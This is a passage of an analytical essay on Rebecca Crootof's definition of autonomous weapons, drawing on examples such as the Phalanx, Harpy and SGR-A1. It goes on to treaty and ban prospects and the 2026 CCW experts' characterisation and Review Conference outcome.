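Without this condition, a manufacturer could take any weapon out of the autonomous class by adding a button. But the condition also makes the definition much less clear than Crootof had promised, because she gives no minimum time and says the time needed will vary with the situation. An Iron Dome crew might have enough time to assess a rocket fired from far away but not one fired from nearby. The battery would then change class between attacks, although nobody had altered it. Yet Crootof had criticised Sharkey for making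 a weapon's class depend on its surroundings, and had insisted that autonomy was about capability, not use.

One could fix this by calling a weapon autonomous if it is *ever* likely to leave its operator too little time. The class would then stay fixed, but it might also include many remotely controlled systems whose crews sometimes fire in a hurry.

Crootof's test is also closer to the campaigners' position than her criticism of them suggests. Asaro had already written that a person forced to approve targets without time to deliberate "may be no better than an automaton", and he also wanted the decision-maker to be trained, well informed and accountable. Crootof says she drew her standard from a list of conditions for meaningful human control issued by the committee Asaro helped found. She declined to require all of those conditions for every attack, because that would forbid many weapons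 already in use.

Part of the disagreement over Iron Dome is about how it works. According to the trade report that Crootof cites, the system prompts the operator for permission to launch. Schmitt and Thurnher, citing a newspaper report and the manufacturer's brochure, say it can also run automatically. If they are right, Iron Dome is already autonomous under Crootof's basic definition, and she does not need the time test to classify it that way.

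Accounts of C-RAM also conflict. Crootof cites a statement that it has no autonomous mode, but the UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2011 of using it "in its automatic mode" in Afghanistan, where a response initiated by a person would have come too late. The two accounts may concern different versions or national practices.

### Brimstone and the South Korean sentry gun

Crootof was less sure of some of her other examples. The Royal Air Force had advertised Brimstone, a British missile for destroying armoured vehicles, as "a fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon". In search mode, its radar compares what lies ahead with a target signature in its memory and keeps searching if the two do not match. Crootof could not tell whether the crew programs it to find one particular target or anything with certain characteristics, and she called it autonomous only in the second case.

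The description of the seeker suggests a general type of target, since a stored signature is more likely to fit a kind of vehicle than one individual tank. The ministry's 2011 note also gives Crootof some support. It describes Brimstone data as directly relevant to a degree of autonomous operation that was "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish and surrounded by little clutter. By the note's own definition, however, the missile the air force had called fully autonomous would be only automated. Brimstone probably belongs to Crootof's class, but this is unproven because none of this evidence establishes what crews program into the missile.

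The SGR-A1 is a stationary armed robot designed to guard the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It detects people, orders them to surrender, watches for signs of surrender and consults human supervisors before it reacts. Crootof reported that South Korea had "allegedly" installed it and that it also had a mode for selecting and attacking targets without human involvement. But POST, the British parliament's science and technology research office, later said that fixed, uncrewed guns were in use on Israel's borders and had only been "trialled in South Korea".

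A trial would show that the gun had been built, but not that an army had adopted it, and Crootof claimed both for autonomous weapons in general. Even a confirmed deployment would not settle the question of the unsupervised mode. Watts helped to catalogue air defences and loitering munitions from public sources, and found that these sources rarely show whether a particular system is autonomous, because outsiders cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. Crootof's capability test can be applied without knowing what the operator did on a given day, but it still requires reliable information about what the software can do.

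The uncertainty is greatest for weapons that might fire at people. Besides the SGR-A1, Crootof lists the Guardium, an Israeli border vehicle that can carry lethal weapons, but she says only that it "may" be able to select and attack targets by itself. Her best-documented cases, the Phalanx and the Harpy, attack missiles, aircraft and radars.

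## What existing weapons imply for a ban or a treaty definition

Crootof thought that the weapons on her list undermined the campaign for a ban in two ways. They showed that existing law does not already forbid autonomous weapons, and they made it unlikely that states would agree to forbid them by treaty. Her legal argument runs as follows:

1. Armed forces already use weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.
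2. They use at least some of these weapons lawfully.
3. A weapon that armed forces can use lawfully is not unlawful in itself.
4. So autonomous weapons, as a class, are not unlawful in themselves.

Schmitt had reached the same conclusion using examples involving SCUD missiles and empty deserts. Crootof thought Schmitt could have made a stronger case with weapons already in service, because campaigners were dismissing his examples as hypothetical.

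### What a lack of protest proves

Crootof's main evidence for the second premise is that hardly anyone criticises the weapons now in use. But silence counts as acceptance only if people know what these weapons do, and she also says that nearly everyone believed autonomous weapons did not exist. She adds that outsiders cannot tell what a weapon like South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can do. If a government believes that a person approves every shot, it has no reason to object to the weapon firing on its own.

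Silence about the Phalanx means more, because how it works is publicly known. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted it. But the case for its lawfulness does not depend on that silence, because shooting down a missile over open water with no civilians nearby is lawful under the ordinary rules. That use gives Crootof's argument the one clear example it needs.

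The sentry gun is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons can be used lawfully. Human supervisors are reportedly consulted before it uses force. Crootof counts this as the lawful use of an autonomous weapon, which fits her definition because the gun is capable of firing alone. But a lawful shot that a person approved doesn't show that the gun could lawfully have fired without approval.

Crootof defended the premise again in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, April 2015), a blog post replying to Sebastian Wuschka. Wuschka had argued that machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so any use of an autonomous weapon breaks the proportionality rule. Crootof agreed that nobody could yet delegate that judgment to a machine, but replied that the law applies to the commander, who must act reasonably on what is known when the weapon is launched.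 A commander who launches a Harpy knows that it will attack only certain radars, in a limited area and for a limited time, and can judge beforehand whether any of those attacks would be excessive.

Sari's analysis raises some doubts about this reply. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual object attacked. Nobody can fully meet it at launch if the weapon has not yet found that object. The commander's proportionality assessment before launch would also be incomplete, because proportionality depends on verification. Sari does not conclude that the Harpy is unlawful. He divides verification between the operator and the machine, which means accepting that the machine does part of what the law requires, something Crootof's appeal to the commander was meant to make unnecessary.

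However, in 2015 she thought that no commander could lawfully send an autonomous weapon on a long unsupervised mission or into unknown surroundings, because too much of what it might meet was unpredictable. She also thought commanders would need training in what each weapon can and cannot do. She concluded that autonomous weapons are lawful as a class, though many uses of them could still be unlawful.

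Campaigners also relied on the Martens Clause, a provision of Additional Protocol I under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. They cited a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 68% of Americans with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. Crootof fairly objected that the survey described robots with no human in the loop and did not mention any programmed restraints. She also argued that nobody had condemned existing weapons on these grounds, again taking silence to mean that people understood the weapons and accepted them.

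On accountability, she answered that a weapon's lawfulness has never depended on whether someone can be punished for its misuse. But she admitted that liability rules might need a finer definition than hers, one that distinguishes an Aegis crew approving each shot from a machine with almost complete autonomy.

### Weapons aimed at people

Crootof herself suggested a better legal objection than the ones campaigners were using. A weapon that cannot recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender may have very few lawful uses against people. Those soldiers are no longer lawful targets, and they are likely to be present wherever there is fighting, even in a desert with no civilians.

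She answered that this objection applies only to anti-personnel weapons. Neither the Phalanx nor the Harpy has to recognise a wounded soldier. This is a good reply to the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful. It also means that we can learn almost nothing from decades of experience with the Phalanx about a weapon that targets infantry.

Crootof thought the SGR-A1 might lawfully fire by itself in parts of the Korean demilitarised zone, where one could presume that anyone present was a combatant or taking part in the fighting. But a North Korean civilian might enter the zone to defect, and a wounded soldier there would still be protected.

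The best-known report of such a weapon attacking people came in 2021, when a United Nations panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, which had reportedly attacked retreating forces in Libya the year before, as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that the panel's account does not show that the munition selected its targets entirely on board. The account is therefore weak evidence of what the Kargu-2 did, and it does not show that using it this way was lawful.

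### Would states give them up?

Crootof's second argument is a prediction:

1. Autonomous weapons in service are effective, and some do things that no other weapon can.
2. States rarely give up lawful weapons of that kind.
3. So states are unlikely to adopt a complete ban, or to obey one.

She based the second premise on nine attempts to ban weapons or methods of war, from crossbows to blinding lasers. She counted a ban as successful only if states adopted it and it limited the weapon's use. She identified eight qualities that seemed to help a ban succeed.

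| Quality that helps a ban | Crootof's view of autonomous weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Causes needless suffering | No; a robot's bullet wounds like any other |
| Indiscriminate by nature | No; armies can use some of them with care |
| Militarily ineffective | No; they react faster than people |
| Other weapons can do the same job | Often not |
| Clear, narrow prohibition | Unlikely; uses are still emerging and breaches are hard to detect |
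| Earlier regulation | None directly relevant |
| Public concern and civil society engagement | Yes; a strong campaign, though little outcry over weapons in use |
| Commitment by states | Too little; only a few had called for a ban |

Of the eight qualities, only civil society engagement favoured a ban, but Crootof did not weigh the qualities against each other, so this count is not an overall score. She also acknowledged exceptions. Chemical weapons had proved useful in battle, yet the ban on them is among the most effective. In 2014 the United States promised to stop producing and acquiring the anti-personnel mines prohibited by a treaty it had not joined, although it still thought they had military value.

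Her premise about unique weapons is most convincing for missile defence. A navy that gave up the Phalanx would need something else that could react within seconds. The Harpy is easier to replace, at least in part, because an aircrew can fire a radar-seeking missile at a radar it has already located.

Support among states has grown since 2015. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the November 2026 Review Conference. But a binding instrument does not have to be a complete ban. Crootof also warned that a treaty has little effect if the states that make and use the weapon do not join.

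Neither of her arguments rules out a partial ban. Several of the successful bans she studied were narrow, like the one on permanently blinding lasers. She saw that excluding defensive weapons would persuade more states to join, but worried that exclusions would defeat other aims of the campaign, such as discouraging military investment in autonomy. A campaigner mainly concerned about machines killing people might accept the exclusions anyway.

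### Four approaches to regulation

One approach is to define autonomous weapons broadly and prohibit only some of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, adopted this approach in 2021. Its definition covers any weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, on the basis of a general "target profile" (ICRC 2022). The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends human supervision and limits on targets, places and duration. This proposal would regulate the Phalanx and prohibit an unsupervised sentry gun.

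The ICRC's plan avoids Crootof's objection to a complete ban, since a navy could admit that it has autonomous weapons without scrapping them. The main difficulty is the boundary between people and objects. A missile that seeks out tanks is aimed at an object with a crew inside, so a treaty would have to specify whether the crew counts as a target. A December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review* faulted opponents of autonomous weapons for defining them too broadly. That criticism is stronger against a total ban than against the ICRC's plan, in which the definition only determines which weapons need rules. ICRC (2026) kept the broad definition and warned that armed forces were loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and against what targets.

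A second option is to exclude existing defensive systems from the definition. The United Kingdom came close to this in 2018, when it told other governments that the Phalanx detects targets within parameters set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. Excluding such systems would reassure navies, but the UK's distinction is hard to apply to other weapons. A Harpy also compares signals with stored parameters, so it too would fall outside the definition, although it searches for targets in enemy territory. An exemption based on defensive purpose would not cover the Harpy, but a weapon's purpose can change. Crootof noted that armies could choose to use many existing weapons more offensively.

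Other scholars would stop trying to define autonomy and instead require that each use of force remain under "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) warn against applying one standard of control to everything from rocket defences to weapons that search for targets among civilians. They suggest that milder control might be enough for some defensive systems. They also criticise a Dutch proposal for leaving the weapon unrestrained after deployment, which they consider especially dangerous near civilians.

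If the degree of control varies with the weapon, however, negotiators must still sort weapons into types. The dispute over definitions then becomes a dispute over how much control is enough. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Crootof observed that the phrase "meaningful human control" was popular with governments that did not agree on what it required, and she argued that existing targeting rules should set the minimum.

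The fourth approach is to adapt existing law gradually. Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman proposed this in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). They expected autonomy to increase in small steps along a continuum and wanted states to develop common standards through weapons reviews and practice. They accepted that highly automated weapons that "some would call" autonomous already existed. Because they did not propose a ban, they did not need to decide whether those weapons counted as autonomous.

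Crootof agreed that existing law applies and would keep developing. But she objected that law made this way grows out of what states have already done in particular circumstances. The states with the most advanced weapons would contribute the most practice. She wanted governments to write rules deliberately and soon, through a regulatory treaty or less formal agreements, while the campaign had their attention.

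Her later work strengthened this case but somewhat weakened her earlier reasoning. In her reply to Wuschka, she had insisted that autonomous weapons are weapons, not commanders. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), she argued that treating them as ordinary weapons understates their capacity for independent action, while comparing them to soldiers overstates it. If she is right, the Phalanx is an imperfect guide to the law that more capable machines will need, even if it belongs to the same class.

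### What the CCW experts agreed

Government experts working under the CCW agreed on a characterisation of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in September 2026. Their June draft, as Sari quotes it, described weapons and connected components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without their operator intervening. By the last day of the September session, the experts had replaced "can" with "is capable of", as Crootof had done with the Pentagon's definition in 2015.

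Before the wording was adopted, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained that whether a weapon is covered depends on its capability rather than the purpose of its design, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. A weapon is not covered if the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. Choosing only a general category of target is not enough to exclude it.

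This reading covers the Harpy, because its crew chooses only a category of radar. It also covers the Phalanx, because that system can engage incoming objects without its crew. Neither its defensive purpose nor the presence of a supervisor exempts the Phalanx, and neither does the fact that it mostly destroys missiles. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) had already specified that a system may still count as lethal when someone uses it only to damage objects.

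The United Kingdom could still repeat its argument that the Phalanx does not "select" anything, and Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. But the UK's argument is hard to reconcile with the chair's explanation, since the gun itself determines which objects meet the parameters set by its crew.

Missiles were the more contentious case. In March 2026 some delegations feared that an earlier draft would cover existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armies can use lawfully. The exception for specific targets, added that month, exempts a missile fired at a known tank but not one sent to find any tank of a given model. Sari explains that simple landmines remain outside the discussion because another CCW protocol regulates them.

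The agreed wording is therefore much closer to Crootof's position than to Schmitt and Thurnher's on the two points that divided them. States could accept such a broad description partly because it bans nothing. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control. Turkey also stressed that the characterisation does not prejudge later agreements. A navy can accept that the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon for the purposes of this report and dispute that again if a treaty would restrict the weapon.

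The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement by 128 countries as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the agreed report "significantly watered down". Governments drew different conclusions from it the following week, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions, and it wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

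In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier. The Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, agreed to less than either proposal. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. They gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and left its legal force open.
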